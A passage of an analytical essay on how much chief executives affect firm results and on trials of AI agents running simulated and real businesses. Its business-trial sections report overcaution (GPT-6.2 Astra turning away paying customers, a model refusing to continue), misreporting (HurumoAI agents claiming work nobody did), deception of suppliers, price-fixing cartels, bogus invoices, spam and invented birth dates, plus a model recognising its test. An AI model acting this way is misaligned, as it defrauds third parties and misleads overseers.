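Sah conjectured that economic performance would vary more in autocracies than in democracies, and Adams and colleagues describe their hypothesis as a reinterpretation of this idea for firms. In both settings, concentrated power seems to make results more variable without clearly changing the average. The argument depends only on people making different mistakes and having different amounts of power to act on them, so there is good reason to expect it to hold in companies as well as countries.

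The size of the effect is much harder to apply to companies. Even a founder who chairs the board has to obey the law, repay lenders and keep customers who can buy elsewhere. Most large companies are more like a democracy, or an autocracy with a working legislature, than like Machel's Mozambique. The estimate of 2.1 points of growth for autocrats is therefore a poor guide to how much a typical chief executive affects profits. It would be more relevant to a company free of most of these limits, such as one with no serious rivals and a founder who controlled the votes.

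Bankruptcy or a takeover, which countries seldom face, can also end a bad chief executive's influence within a few years. By contrast, Machel ruled for eleven years and Mao for nearly 27. Bankruptcies and takeovers limit the harm to shareholders, but they also remove some of the worst cases from company data.

Whether a wider spread of results is acceptable depends on who bears it. An investor with shares in 100 companies loses little if powerful chief executives ruin some and greatly improve others, as long as the average return does not fall. Most employees have only one job and most citizens only one country, so they cannot offset a disastrous leader with a brilliant one elsewhere.

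## What broad judgement is worth

A chief executive with plenty of discretion can do a lot of good or harm, depending on their choices. Broad-domain judgement, the ability to make good decisions across many different fields with incomplete information and slow feedback, may improve those choices. If the best executives owe their results to this ability, evidence that executives matter is also evidence that the ability is valuable.

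Suppose the head of a food company is deciding whether to buy a foreign rival. Knowing the usual profit margin on frozen food is specialist knowledge, and reading the whole contract takes effort. Authority helps the executive push the purchase past doubtful colleagues, a friendship with the rival's owner may lower the price, and skill at managing people may keep the rival's best staff. The executive uses judgement to weigh the price, the currency, the politics and the company's ability to absorb the rival, and then to decide. That judgement is broad if the executive also decides well about a lawsuit next month and a factory closure the month after.

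### From executives to judgement

The inference from "executives matter" to "broad judgement is valuable" needs four premises:

1. A company's results depend on who runs it.
2. This is largely because some executives make better decisions, not because they work harder, have more power, know more people or manage staff better.
3. Their decisions are better because of an ability that works across fields, not because they know one firm or industry well.
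4. Someone with more of this ability than the people firms now appoint would get better results still.

There is good evidence that results depend on who is in charge, at least in some firms. It is much harder to show that decisions are the reason, because the usual measures capture everything about a person at once:

| Evidence | What it could reflect besides judgement |
|---|---|
| CEO effect in company accounts | Effort, contacts, authority, colleagues, lasting luck |
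| Share prices after sudden deaths | Ties to customers, pay, a founder's hold over the board |
| Losses during hospital stays | Lost working time |
| Policies that follow a manager | A taste for debt or takeovers, specialist skills |
| Expulsion of Jewish managers | Education, business connections |
| Differences between store managers | Handling of staff, since head office made the large decisions |

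The best sign that executives' decisions matter is that when Danish executives were bereaved, their firms lost more in industries where executives have more to decide. But those decisions could have depended on industry knowledge as much as on general ability.

In Bertrand and Schoar's data, managers' success followed them to new firms only weakly, and even that weak link may be due to chance. If broad judgement were the main source of profit, the link should be stronger.

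### How firm size multiplies talent

Some economists have instead tried to infer the value of talent from what firms pay for it. Gabaix and Landier (2008), in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?*, and Terviö (2008), in *The Difference That CEOs Make*, use assignment models. In these models each firm needs one chief executive, nobody can run two firms, and firms compete for the best people. In Gabaix and Landier's version,

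gain from a better chief executive = C × S^γ × difference in talent

Here S is the firm's size, measured by the market value of its shares plus its debt, and C is how strongly talent affects that value. The exponent γ (gamma) determines how the gain grows with size. If γ is 1, a given improvement in talent raises the value of every firm by the same percentage, so the dollar gain is proportional to the firm's size. If large firms are harder to change, γ is below 1.

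Suppose manager A would make any firm worth 0.02% more than manager B would. That difference is worth $20 million to a $100 billion company and $2 million to a $10 billion company. The larger company will outbid the smaller one for A, who will therefore earn between $2 million and $20 million more than B. The pay gap is large, even though the two are almost equally good, because the companies bidding for them are large.

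With hundreds of firms and candidates, every firm and candidate has close competitors, so there is little left to bargain over. Each firm pays its chief executive slightly more than the next smaller firm does, and these differences add up. An executive's pay therefore depends on all the firms and executives ranked below, as Autor (2026) explains in the lecture slides *Superstars and Mediocrities*.

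Gabaix and Landier applied the model to the 250th largest American firm, which was worth $25 billion. Chief executives at that level earned about $8.34 million a year. If the firm could replace the 250th most talented chief executive with the most talented one for a year, at no extra pay, its value would rise by

½ × (1 − 250^(−2/3)) × $8.34 million ÷ $25 billion = 0.016%

The ½ and the 2/3 come from two patterns in the data. First, a firm eight times as large as another pays its chief executive about twice as much. Second, the second largest firm is about half the size of the largest, the third largest is about a third the size, and so on.

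A gain of 0.016% is about $4 million for the $25 billion firm and $160 million for a firm worth $1 trillion. The larger figure depends on γ being 1, a value that fits Gabaix and Landier's pay data. If γ were 0.9, the gain at the $1 trillion firm would be about $110 million.

The model also implies that the top-ranked chief executive earns 6.3 times as much as the 250th, or about $44 million more. The $25 billion firm would lose money by paying that much extra for a gain of $4 million, but the $1 trillion firm would gain much more than the extra pay.

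Terviö also concluded that pay varies mostly because firms differ, and that the implied differences in ability are small. According to Gabaix and Landier, an earlier version of Terviö's paper estimated the loss in 1999 if every head of the 1,000 largest firms had been only as able as the lowest-ranked one. Shareholders and executives together would have lost $25–37 billion, five to seven times what these executives earned. Small differences in ability can therefore be worth a lot in total, even though they barely change the value of any one firm.

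### What the model takes for granted

The 0.016% is inferred from a model, not measured from what executives did. The model starts from pay and firm size, assumes that competition for talent explains the pay, and calculates the difference in talent that would account for it. If boards paid twice as much for reasons unrelated to talent, the estimated difference in talent would double. Gabaix and Landier show that this could easily happen. In their model, if a tenth of firms decide to pay twice as much as similar firms, competition doubles the pay of every chief executive.

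Errors of this kind would still leave the estimate small, since pay would have to be about 60 times higher for the estimate to reach 1%. Gabaix and Landier also give a simpler argument for a low figure. If a $25 billion firm won't pay an extra $25 million for a better-regarded chief executive, its board must expect that person to add less than 0.1% to the firm's value. This argument doesn't depend on the details of the model, but it shows only what the board believes.

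The model has predicted pay fairly well. Between 1980 and 2003, the value of large American firms and the pay of their chief executives both rose about sixfold. In *CEO Pay and Firm Size*, Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat found that firm value fell by 17% and pay by 28% between 2007 and 2009, and that both rose by about a fifth over the next two years. But pay would follow firm value even if boards were wrong about who was talented. The model also doesn't explain why American executives' pay hardly changed between 1936 and 1970.

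Two other assumptions are doubtful. The model ranks all executives on a single scale, so the best person for one firm is the best for every firm. This conflicts with Bandiera and colleagues' evidence that different firms need different types of chief executive. The model also treats a firm's size as given. *The Economics of Super Managers* objects that new chief executives often sell assets and reshape firms to suit their own strengths, and that a mutual fund grows because its manager is good.

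The estimate also looks tiny next to the share price reactions to sudden deaths, which had a standard deviation of about 7% of a firm's value. The gap exists partly because most of those firms were small, and because a death affects many future years instead of one. But the main reason may be that "talent" in the model means what the market expects from a person's record and characteristics. Gabaix and Landier say true differences in talent are surely greater.

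Suppose two candidates look equally good and would accept the same pay, but one would raise a firm's value by 5% and the other would lower it by 5%. They have the same talent in the model because no board can tell them apart. The 0.016% is therefore an estimate of what a firm gains by hiring a more highly regarded executive, and good judgement could be worth far more to a firm that could reliably identify it.

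### Generalist chief executives

Researchers have also tried to test whether breadth itself is valuable. *Generalists versus Specialists* (Custódio, Ferreira and Matos, 2012) uses an index built from the careers of 4,451 chief executives of American companies between 1993 and 2007. Executives scored higher if they had worked in more positions, firms and industries, had been a chief executive elsewhere, or had worked at a company with several divisions.

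Chief executives who scored above the median earned 19% more than the others, or about $850,000 a year, after adjustments for the firm and the person. When a firm replaced a specialist with a generalist from outside, pay rose about 27%. The premium was higher at firms in difficulty or making large acquisitions. It was statistically significant in companies with several lines of business but not in those with one. We would expect this pattern if breadth helps people deal with unfamiliar problems.

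However, Custódio and colleagues found no significant link between the index and company performance. Generalists may add value and receive all of it as pay, or the test may have been too weak to detect an effect. But generalists could earn more just because more firms would hire them. Suppose two executives are each worth $10 million a year to their firm, but a specialist could earn only $3 million elsewhere and a generalist could earn $8 million. The firm has to pay the generalist more to keep them, although both do the job equally well.

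The index also records where people have worked, not how well they decided. Michael Dell, who founded a computer company in 1984 and was still running it, is in the bottom tenth. Yet the founder of a large company has to make decisions about products, finance, law and staff. Someone can develop broad judgement in a narrow career, and a person with a varied career may have made mediocre decisions in several industries.

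Share prices give more direct evidence that generalists are valuable. Betzer, Lee and colleagues, in *Are Generalists Beneficial to Corporate Shareholders?*, applied the same index to 101 chief executives who died suddenly. For each standard deviation increase in the index, the abnormal return over the three days around the announcement of the death was 2.3 percentage points lower. They found no clear relationship for chairmen and presidents who were not chief executives. Among 345 chief executives who left for other reasons unrelated to the firm's condition, shareholders also reacted worse to the departures of generalists.

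The result held when Betzer and colleagues adjusted for elite education, business degrees and the person's age when they first became a chief executive. Firms whose new chief executive had a broader career also tended to have higher profit margins over the next three years, though the results for return on assets were less consistent.

Sudden deaths happen at random times, but the specialists who died may have differed from the generalists in more than breadth. Founders tend to have narrower careers, so investors may have welcomed some specialists' deaths because they were old founders whom the board couldn't remove, not because they lacked breadth. Betzer and colleagues adjusted for age, tenure and founder status, but adjusting for each separately may not capture a reaction that depends on a combination of them. People who have worked in many firms also know more people, and adjusting for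 where they studied doesn't remove the value of those contacts.

Breadth is also hard to separate from expertise. *How Do CEOs Matter?* (Custódio and Metzger, 2013) examines how a chief executive's industry expertise affects the returns from acquisitions. Suppose a chief executive who once worked in packaging buys a packaging company and gets a good price because they know which of its machines are obsolete. This is specialist knowledge, but the generalist index would score the executive higher for having worked in another industry. A varied career may be valuable because it gives executives several kinds of specialist knowledge, without improving their decisions in unfamiliar fields.

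### Why boards struggle to recognise judgement

A chief executive makes only a few very large decisions, and chance affects how each turns out. Suppose one executive has a 60% chance of getting each decision right and another has a 50% chance. After ten decisions each, the better executive will have more right only 59% of the time. They will tie 16% of the time, and the worse one will be ahead 25% of the time. Each would have to make about 140 such decisions for the better executive to have a 95% chance of being ahead.

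Feedback is also slow. The outcome of a merger may not be clear for years, by which time prices, rivals and staff have changed. Nobody sees what would have happened without the merger, and a bad decision can turn out well through luck. A developer can test an AI system on the same simulated decision hundreds of times, which a board can't do with a human candidate.

Boards therefore rely on reputation and past results, which often reflect the firm as much as the person. Custódio and colleagues cite research that found boards paid outside candidates extra for their previous firm's performance, and that companies that paid a larger premium tended to do worse afterwards. Liu, Shi and Wei (2019), in *Generalist versus Specialist CEOs*, predict that generalists will overstate their ability more than specialists do, because shareholders know less about a generalist's ability than the generalist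 does. They argue that boards respond by linking generalists' pay more closely to the firm's performance. This may discourage some weak candidates, but it still partly rewards luck.

### The people boards never appoint

Nearly all this evidence comes from people whom boards chose to appoint. Studying only people already selected for a job understates how much ability matters across a wider population, a problem called range restriction.

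Suppose judgement has a standard deviation of 1 unit among everyone who could run a company, and each unit adds 2 percentage points to return on assets. Everything else that affects the return has a standard deviation of 5 points. Judgement then accounts for 4 ÷ (4 + 25), or 14%, of the variance in returns. If boards appoint only people with similar judgement, so that its standard deviation falls to 0.3 units, judgement accounts for 0.36 ÷ 25.36, or 1.4%, of the variance, even though each unit still adds 2 points.

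Selection can also hide the value of judgement when the people appointed with weaker judgement are stronger in other ways. Suppose judgement and contacts are equally useful, and a board appoints people whose scores on the two add up to 12. An executive with 8 for judgement and 4 for contacts does as well as one with 4 for judgement and 8 for contacts, so judgement seems to make no difference, although either of them would do better with more of it.

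The assignment model's estimate has the same limitation, because it compares the very best-regarded executive with the 250th in a country with millions of managers. Extending Gabaix and Landier's formula to lower ranks gives these losses for a $25 billion firm that had someone else in charge for a year instead of the top-ranked executive:

| Rank of the replacement | Loss of value | In dollars |
|---|---|---|
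| 250th | 0.016% | $4 million |
| 1,000th | 0.042% | $10 million |
| 10,000th | 0.19% | $49 million |
| 1,000,000th | 4.2% | $1.05 billion |

The last two rows are illustrations, because the formula describes the top of the talent distribution and may not hold so far down. But they show how top executives can differ little from one another but greatly from an ordinary manager. Gabaix and Landier suggest that talent varies less at the top than in the middle, which could be one reason researchers have found larger differences among medium-sized firms.

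Cases where the pool of candidates actually changed also suggest that the wider range matters. One is the Chilean hospital reform that Muñoz and Otero studied, though its benefit may have come more from teachable management skills than from broad judgement.

Range restriction is a good reason to think that the usual estimates understate the harm of appointing someone with much worse judgement. It is a weaker reason to expect large gains from someone with much better judgement than any current executive, because no firm in the data has been run by such a person. The gains depend partly on how many mistakes are left to avoid. If a company considers ten bad acquisitions, perfect judgement could prevent five more than a chief executive who already rejects five, but only one more than a chief executive who already rejects nine.

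## AI agents tested at running businesses

Nearly all the executives in the data had first persuaded a board to hire them, a selection that AI agents have not gone through. Researchers have tested agents in simulated companies, where the researchers control the market, and in small real businesses, where they don't. The best agents made money in the simulations, though not reliably. Most agents lost money when they dealt with real customers.

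### A simulated software company

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) is the broadest of these tests. An agent runs a software subscription firm for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million and no customers. Its score is the firm's cash at the end. If cash falls below zero, the firm is bankrupt and the run stops.

The agent makes its decisions week by week and can take any number of steps each week. It has 34 tools for tasks such as setting prices, buying advertising, funding research and negotiating with large customers. It can also write code to search 19 tables of orders, payments, cancellations and complaints.

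The market has 26 groups of customers. The agent can't see their budgets or tastes and has to infer them only from who subscribes, cancels or complains. A customer will subscribe only if the product's quality is at least what they expect at that price. Suppose a customer expects 40 points of quality at $20 a month and 60 points at $30. A product with 50 points will sell to them at $20 but not at $30.

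Consequences also arrive late. The simulator tracks each customer's satisfaction as a moving average:

satisfaction today = λ × satisfaction yesterday + (1 − λ) × today's surplus of quality

A cut in support spending can raise this week's cash but ruin the firm months later. If λ is 0.9, and the cut turns a surplus of 10 points into a shortfall of 10, satisfaction takes a week to become negative. Customers decide whether to cancel only when their next bill is due. Unhappy customers also damage the firm's reputation, so each advertising dollar brings in fewer new customers.

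Rivals make this harder by launching better products that raise customers' expectations. A launch can match 20–50% of the improvements the agent has made for all its customers. Improvements for just one group are harder to copy.

Chen and colleagues ran 16 models three times each. The table shows some of the results from the July 2026 version of their paper:

| Player | Cash after best run | Bankruptcies in three runs | Average days survived |
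|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 | 462 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 | 294 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 | 378 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,000 | 0 | 500 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $71,000 | 1 | 414 |
| GPT-5.5 | $33,000 | 2 | 401 |
| Grok 4.20 | – | 3 | 36 |
| Fixed rule | $15.8 million | – | 500 |

Only the first three models finished any run with more money than they started with, and 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy. GPT-5.5 had $6.6 million at one point in its best run, then lost nearly all of it.

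The best-run figures overstate what an owner could expect from putting a model in charge, because the owner would get only one run. GPT-5.6 Sol finished with $11.3 million once and went bankrupt at around day 190 the other two times. If we count a bankruptcy as zero, its average is $3.8 million. Every run used the same random seed, which fixes the simulator's random draws. A model therefore faced much the same market each time, so most of the variation between its runs probably comes from its own choices. The ranking could change in a different market, since only one seed was used.

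No model beat the fixed rule, a short program that uses no AI when it runs. It sets prices, usage limits and product tiers once, concentrates its advertising and development money on a few customer groups, and adjusts server capacity to recent demand. Chen and colleagues chose its settings by trying many combinations in the same simulator and keeping the best, whereas the models had to learn about the market while their mistakes cost them money. The result shows that a simple, steady policy could have done better than any of the models, but not that a manager could have picked that policy on the first day.

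Chen and colleagues also roughly estimate the most anyone could earn at about $2.2 billion. Fable 5's best run reached 0.6% of that. The estimate adds up what all 26 groups would pay at the highest prices they would accept, so getting close to it would take knowledge that no player has. The paper gives no scores for human players, so it is hard to say whether $12.6 million is a good result.

Results also differed between versions of the test. The Chinese financial site 金融界 reported in *AI老板500天模拟经营* (2026) that Fable 5's best run in June ended with $47.1 million, almost four times the July figure, and that neither of its two completed runs went bankrupt. Chen and colleagues explain on the project page that a third run stopped because the model refused to continue, and that the older Opus 4.8 sometimes took over in the other two. Both versions had the same number of tools, database tables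 and customer groups. The gap could be due to changes in the simulator's settings or to chance, since each version rests on two or three runs. Neither version covers the newer Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

Of the three profitable models, only Fable 5 still had a working business at the end of the simulation. Opus 4.8 built a large customer base in its best run but had no customers left by the middle of the simulation, and GPT-5.6 Sol had none by day 420. Both counted as successes because they still had the cash. Running down a business makes sense when the simulation ends on day 500, but the owners of a real company would also care what the business was worth after that.

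The stronger models seemed to understand the market better. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 forecast their cash four weeks ahead more accurately than three weak models, and put more of their advertising into the channels that worked. Fable 5 spent 88% of its development money on improvements for particular customer groups, which rivals copy more slowly, while Grok 4.20 spent 11%. These comparisons cover only a handful of models, so they can't show which habit produced the profit.

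When Chen and colleagues shortened the simulation to 50 days, every model they tested finished below $1 million. They conclude that most models are weak at pursuing short-term goals too. This doesn't follow, because firms in their simulator must invest long before they earn the money back, and perhaps nobody could have made a profit in 50 days.

The software around a model also affected its results. In the main tests, a simple program erased the agent's history each week, leaving only its instructions and a file of its own notes. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took fewer steps and did worse when they worked through Claude Code and Codex, their developers' own coding programs. A score on this test therefore reflects both the model and its software, much as a chief executive's record partly reflects the firm.

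### A year with a vending machine

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business, runs a simpler simulation with more recent results, called *Vending-Bench 2*. An agent starts with $500 and has a year to make money from one vending machine in San Francisco. It finds suppliers, haggles by email, restocks the machine and sets prices. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds.

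These are average final balances for some of the leading models, to the nearest hundred dollars. The figures for Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 come from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), and the rest from Andon Labs:

| Model | Final balance |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,500 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
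| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,600 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |

The best models multiply their money about thirtyfold, and Andon Labs finds that the record has risen by roughly $820 a month. But newer models don't always earn more. Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5, which earned only slightly more than Opus 4.7.

Running an AI manager for a simulated year costs $810 in fees with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). If the sales were real, Astra would make about $14,200 after subtracting fees and the initial $500, and Sol about $13,800, so the fees would erase most of Astra's lead.

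Some agents made their money partly by deceiving suppliers. Opus 5.5 told one supplier that it was paying another $1.00 for a soda when it was actually paying $1.35, and the supplier matched the false price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had charged it for. When several agents ran machines at the same location, Opus 5 proposed or joined a price-fixing cartel in all six games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about 30 times and rejected it each time.

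GPT-6 Astra scored high and Andon Labs never caught it lying, so dishonesty wasn't necessary for a high score. The simulation may make lying look more profitable than it is. Chen and colleagues point out that a language model plays the suppliers and can reward promises no real supplier would believe. A real wholesaler in San Francisco could ask to see an invoice or warn other wholesalers.

According to 新智元, Fable 5.2 recognised the test and recalled details from the paper that described it. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a possible trap. It placed small orders, missed bulk discounts and paid about 40% more than necessary for its goods. Andon Labs thinks this caution explains only part of the low score. Still, a model that recognises a test may perform better or worse in a real business, and developers will find this harder to rule out as descriptions of their tests enter the training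 data.

An agent with broad-domain judgement that runs one business well should also run another well. Four models have scores in both the July CEO-Bench results and Andon Labs' top ten. Their order is nearly the same, except that GPT-5.6 Sol leads Opus 4.7 at the software company and trails it at the vending machine. The gaps differ greatly in size. GPT-5.6 Sol's best software company ended with 160 times as much cash as Opus 4.7's, which had lost most of its starting money, while GPT-5.6 Sol's vending business ended with 12% less than Opus 4.7's. The Fable models fit the pattern less well, since Fable 5 led CEO-Bench but its successor, Fable 5.1, made only $5,422 on Vending-Bench, about half as much as Opus 5.

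### Businesses with real customers

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. This trial, Project Vend, is the best-known one with real customers. The model chose the stock, set prices and answered customers, while people did the physical work. It sold some goods below cost, gave discounts to customers who asked, and lost money.

Anthropic later gave the shop newer models, better tools and a second AI agent as chief executive. The shop began to make money, but Anthropic doubted that the chief executive was the reason, because it had approved most of the generous treatment of customers that it was supposed to stop. Requiring the shopkeeper to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price seemed to help more than adding the chief executive did.

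Andon Labs has since moved into ordinary retail. The technology podcast Latent Space describes Andon Market as a physical shop run by an AI agent, with human employees hired by the agent. Another of the company's agents, Mona, had made 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales and had accepted a loss on one event for publicity, according to the news aggregator Distill Intelligence. The sales figure does not measure profit, and a new shop with an AI manager attracts customers who are curious about the manager.

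The journalist Evan Ratliff gave AI agents even more of the organisation at HurumoAI, a start-up he founded in 2025, where they filled the executive posts as well as the junior ones. The agents reported progress on work that nobody had done. They did little until Ratliff prompted them, and could then keep talking to one another until they used up their credit. Ratliff therefore still had to decide when work should start and stop, and check whether the agents had done it.

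Later trials gave agents more freedom. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each got $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing and together lost nearly $3,200, including about $2,800 spent on running the models. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for $12,431 for work it had not done, and the researchers immediately cancelled the invoices. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from an online forum and spammed them. Almost every agent spent most of its time deliberately idle, and one paused for more than 40 hours straight.

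Telling an agent to make as much money as possible, with no other limits, encourages some of this behaviour. In December 2026 Andon Labs published a trial with stricter rules, *Make Me a Million-Bench*. Three models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece and ran them for 77 hours. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business had a bank account, a card, web hosting and email. The rules barred the agents from contacting strangers to make sales, and required them to deliver within 24 hours and make refunds easy.

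| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

All 15 businesses lost money, $2,742 in total, not counting the cost of running the models. GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent little. It filed 21 requests for human help, refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, and turned away paying customers because it interpreted the delivery rule too strictly. Andon Labs says that Astra had calculated that doing nothing would be the most profitable strategy. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) adds that this conclusion was based more on pessimism than on data. The conclusion was still correct by the test's own measure, because a business that spent nothing would have beaten all 15.

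Fable 5.2 came closer to running a business. It sold printed funeral programmes, and energy reports for builders who needed permits. The funeral business shows that sales alone can be a poor measure of success. It took in $338 from two customers but lost $503, more than any of the other 14 businesses.

All 12 sales came through Google advertisements. Faisal reports that 1.7% of the clicks on Fable 5.2's advertisements led to a purchase, compared with about 4% for a typical human-run business. At 4%, the same clicks would have produced about 26 sales instead of 11, and roughly $940 more in revenue. Fable 5.2's five businesses together lost $1,013, so they would almost have broken even before the cost of filling the extra orders. This makes Andon Labs' view that models are getting close to running a profitable business more plausible than it looks from the league table. But 12 sales is a very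 small sample, and few human founders would expect a profit within four days either.

The agents also differed in what they would do without permission. Gemini 4 Neon completed tasks that the others passed to a person, but it twice entered invented birth dates on forms and promised customers things it didn't yet have. Fable 5.2 refused to give a false birth date. Many business services are designed for companies run by a person with a legal identity, so an agent has to involve a human, go without the service or lie.

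Most of these trials began with a new business, whereas a chief executive usually inherits one. In July 2026 Skyfall AI announced that it planned to buy a firm and install an AI chief executive, which would put an agent in charge of existing customers and commitments. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes a much smaller attempt, in which the model took over a live phone app with 61 users and had 24 hours to make it grow. The model made several useful changes to the app's code, then spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. It ended with 66 users, no new revenue and a loss of $447. Only about $100 of that came from its bank account and card, so the rest was presumably the cost of running the model.

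### What part of the job the tests measure

An executive affects results by making decisions, motivating people, coordinating their work and setting up routines. The simulations mainly test decision-making. They also test a kind of coordination, because an agent that buys advertising without enough server capacity will lose the customers it gains. They don't test motivating or teaching people, since neither simulation has staff. Lazear and colleagues found that the same workers produced much more under some supervisors than others, so an agent could do well in both simulations and still be a poor boss. Andon Labs' shops are a better test of this, although one shop with a few employees isn't enough to separate the manager's effect from the location's.

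The simulations also simplify the decisions. Chen and colleagues represent a product by a single measure of quality because they found no reliable way to judge an agent's ideas for changing it, so an agent can decide how much to spend on improving the software but not what the software should do. They also leave out fundraising, security and legal compliance. The agent has no board that can overrule it or colleagues who can object. In terms of the earlier model of discretion, the simulations give agents a much larger θ than most chief executives have, so differences between agents should look larger than they would in an ordinary company.

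Allen and McDonald (2026) gave 34 models an exercise in choosing a company's strategy and compared them with 249 MBA students who had taken the same exercise. Some models from early 2025 beat the students' average, but later models tended to favour the existing business and scored below that average. Protecting the existing business is often the right choice, so one exercise can't show whether this caution is a general weakness. But it resembles the behaviour of GPT-6.2 Astra, which avoided losses by hardly trading, and of Fable 5.2 at the vending machine. General improvements in AI models evidently don't guarantee better business decisions.

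Other tests cover work that an executive would normally delegate. The training-data company Turing also has a test called CEO Bench, which is unrelated to the Princeton one. Weichsel (2026) describes it as a set of financial and operational tasks at a fictional sleep-products company, with more than 1,100 files to search. The test sets the tasks in advance, but deciding what needs doing is a large part of an executive's job. Even the best models fall short of some employers' standards for delegated work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

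AI agents do much better at directing AI research. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended research problems. The model chose which experiments a separate coding agent would run, then interpreted the results. Twenty-four human experts had worked on the same problems. Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt at each problem, so it would have needed about 43 hours of computing where that attempt needed 100.

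This is stronger evidence of good judgement than any of the business tests provide, because it compares the model with capable people who faced the same choices. Yet Opus 5.5 scored below its predecessor on Vending-Bench. One likely reason is that experiments give clearer feedback than business decisions. A researcher gets a measured result and can repeat the experiment with one thing changed, whereas a company that raises its prices may lose customers months later for reasons nobody can isolate. Models may also know far more about AI research than about wholesale soft drinks. Under either explanation, a model's skill at choosing experiments is a poor guide to how well it would choose a company's strategy.

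## What the human evidence implies for automating executive jobs

Trials of AI agents in business are still small and short, so people debating whether to give them executive jobs rely heavily on evidence about human executives. That evidence seems to support two arguments for automation that start from opposite premises.

### Cheap AI and better AI

The cheap-AI argument goes like this:

1. It makes little difference to a company's results which person is chief executive.
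2. Almost anyone could therefore do the job about as well.
3. An AI agent costs far less than a chief executive.
4. The company should therefore appoint an AI agent.

The better-AI argument goes like this:

1. It makes a great difference to a company's results which person is chief executive.
2. The difference comes mainly from the quality of executives' decisions.
3. AI agents will make better decisions than any human executive.
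4. Even a small improvement is worth billions to a large company, so it should appoint an AI agent.

The second step of the cheap-AI argument is wrong because the replacement difference is not the same as the cost of absence. In the earlier example of a firm with $1 billion in assets, choosing between managers A and B matters little. But the firm earns 10% under A and 2% with nobody in charge, so under an AI agent that did half as much good as A, it would earn 6%, or $40 million a year less than under A. An agent could even be worse than nobody, because it can take harmful actions, such as signing bad contracts, that nobody would take if the post were empty. In Bottleneck Labs' trial, one agent sent strangers invoices for work it had not done.

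At a large company, automating an executive's job would save an amount in pay that is small compared with what a worse executive could cost. The $25 billion firm in Gabaix and Landier's paper paid its chief executive about $8 million a year. Their formula implies that replacing that person with the 10,000th best executive would lose the firm about $45 million a year, though the formula is unreliable so far down the ranking.

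The saving matters more in a very small business. A shop with $500,000 in assets that pays its manager $50,000 would raise its ROA by 10 percentage points if software could do the same work for free. But young and small firms suffered most when their founders died, so their managers' work may be the hardest to replace.

The better-AI argument assumes things that the evidence on human executives doesn't establish. Executives' results may depend as much on their contacts, authority and knowledge of one firm as on good decisions. If whoever is in charge has a large effect, a bad AI executive would do great damage. A company also gains an advantage over its rivals only if they can't rent the same agent. If every firm had the same AI executive, customers might receive most of the gain through lower prices.

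Both arguments also ignore range restriction. The data cover only people whom boards appointed, so we can infer little from them about an executive who is far better or far worse. An AI agent could be far better in some ways and far worse in others. Anthropic notes that agents can work for longer than people and have broader knowledge than anyone, but are prone to making things up and to exploiting flaws in how people grade their work. An agent might read a thousand contracts accurately and then invent a date of birth on a form, a mistake that a person capable of the same reading would rarely make.

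### Copying the chief executive

Software also differs from a person in ways unrelated to how good its decisions are. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) imagines a company whose workers and managers are all AI systems able to do basically anything a human can. Such a company could make as many copies of its best engineer, its best team or its chief executive as it had the computer chips to run.

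Copying would bring the difference between an AI executive and its replacement close to zero, because the company could replace a failed executive with another copy that had the same records. A startup would no longer lose its founder's unwritten knowledge when the founder left. Having no executive would still harm the company, so some copy would need to be running.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, for example, can't directly oversee 200,000 employees. Patel suggests that copies of an "AI Sundar" could replace all 30,000 middle managers, plan every product and answer every customer. A central version would learn from what all the copies saw. In Dessein and Santos's theory, managers specialise because their attention is scarce, so an executive without that limit could follow marketing and operations equally well.

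But human employees would still have limited attention, however many copies managed them, and would have to understand a new strategy before carrying it out. The full benefit therefore depends on automating the staff too, as Patel assumes.

Patel also suggests that Google could sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing for its AI chief executive, which could simulate thousands of strategies before choosing one. For a company worth $4 trillion, that is 2.5% of its value every year. Gabaix and Landier estimate that having the best-regarded chief executive instead of the 250th adds 0.016% to a company's value each year. True differences in ability are probably larger, but to pay for itself, the spending would have to add about 150 times as much as they estimate.

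More computing removes only some kinds of error. Suppose a simulation of a merger has a random error of $10 billion, and also overstates the profit by $5 billion because it misjudges how regulators will react. Averaging 10,000 simulations cuts the random error to $0.1 billion but doesn't reduce the $5 billion overstatement. The company can correct that only with better information about regulators. Patel accepts that even a fully automated firm would need to check its plans against real profits and losses. He is only 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

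### Who solves which problems

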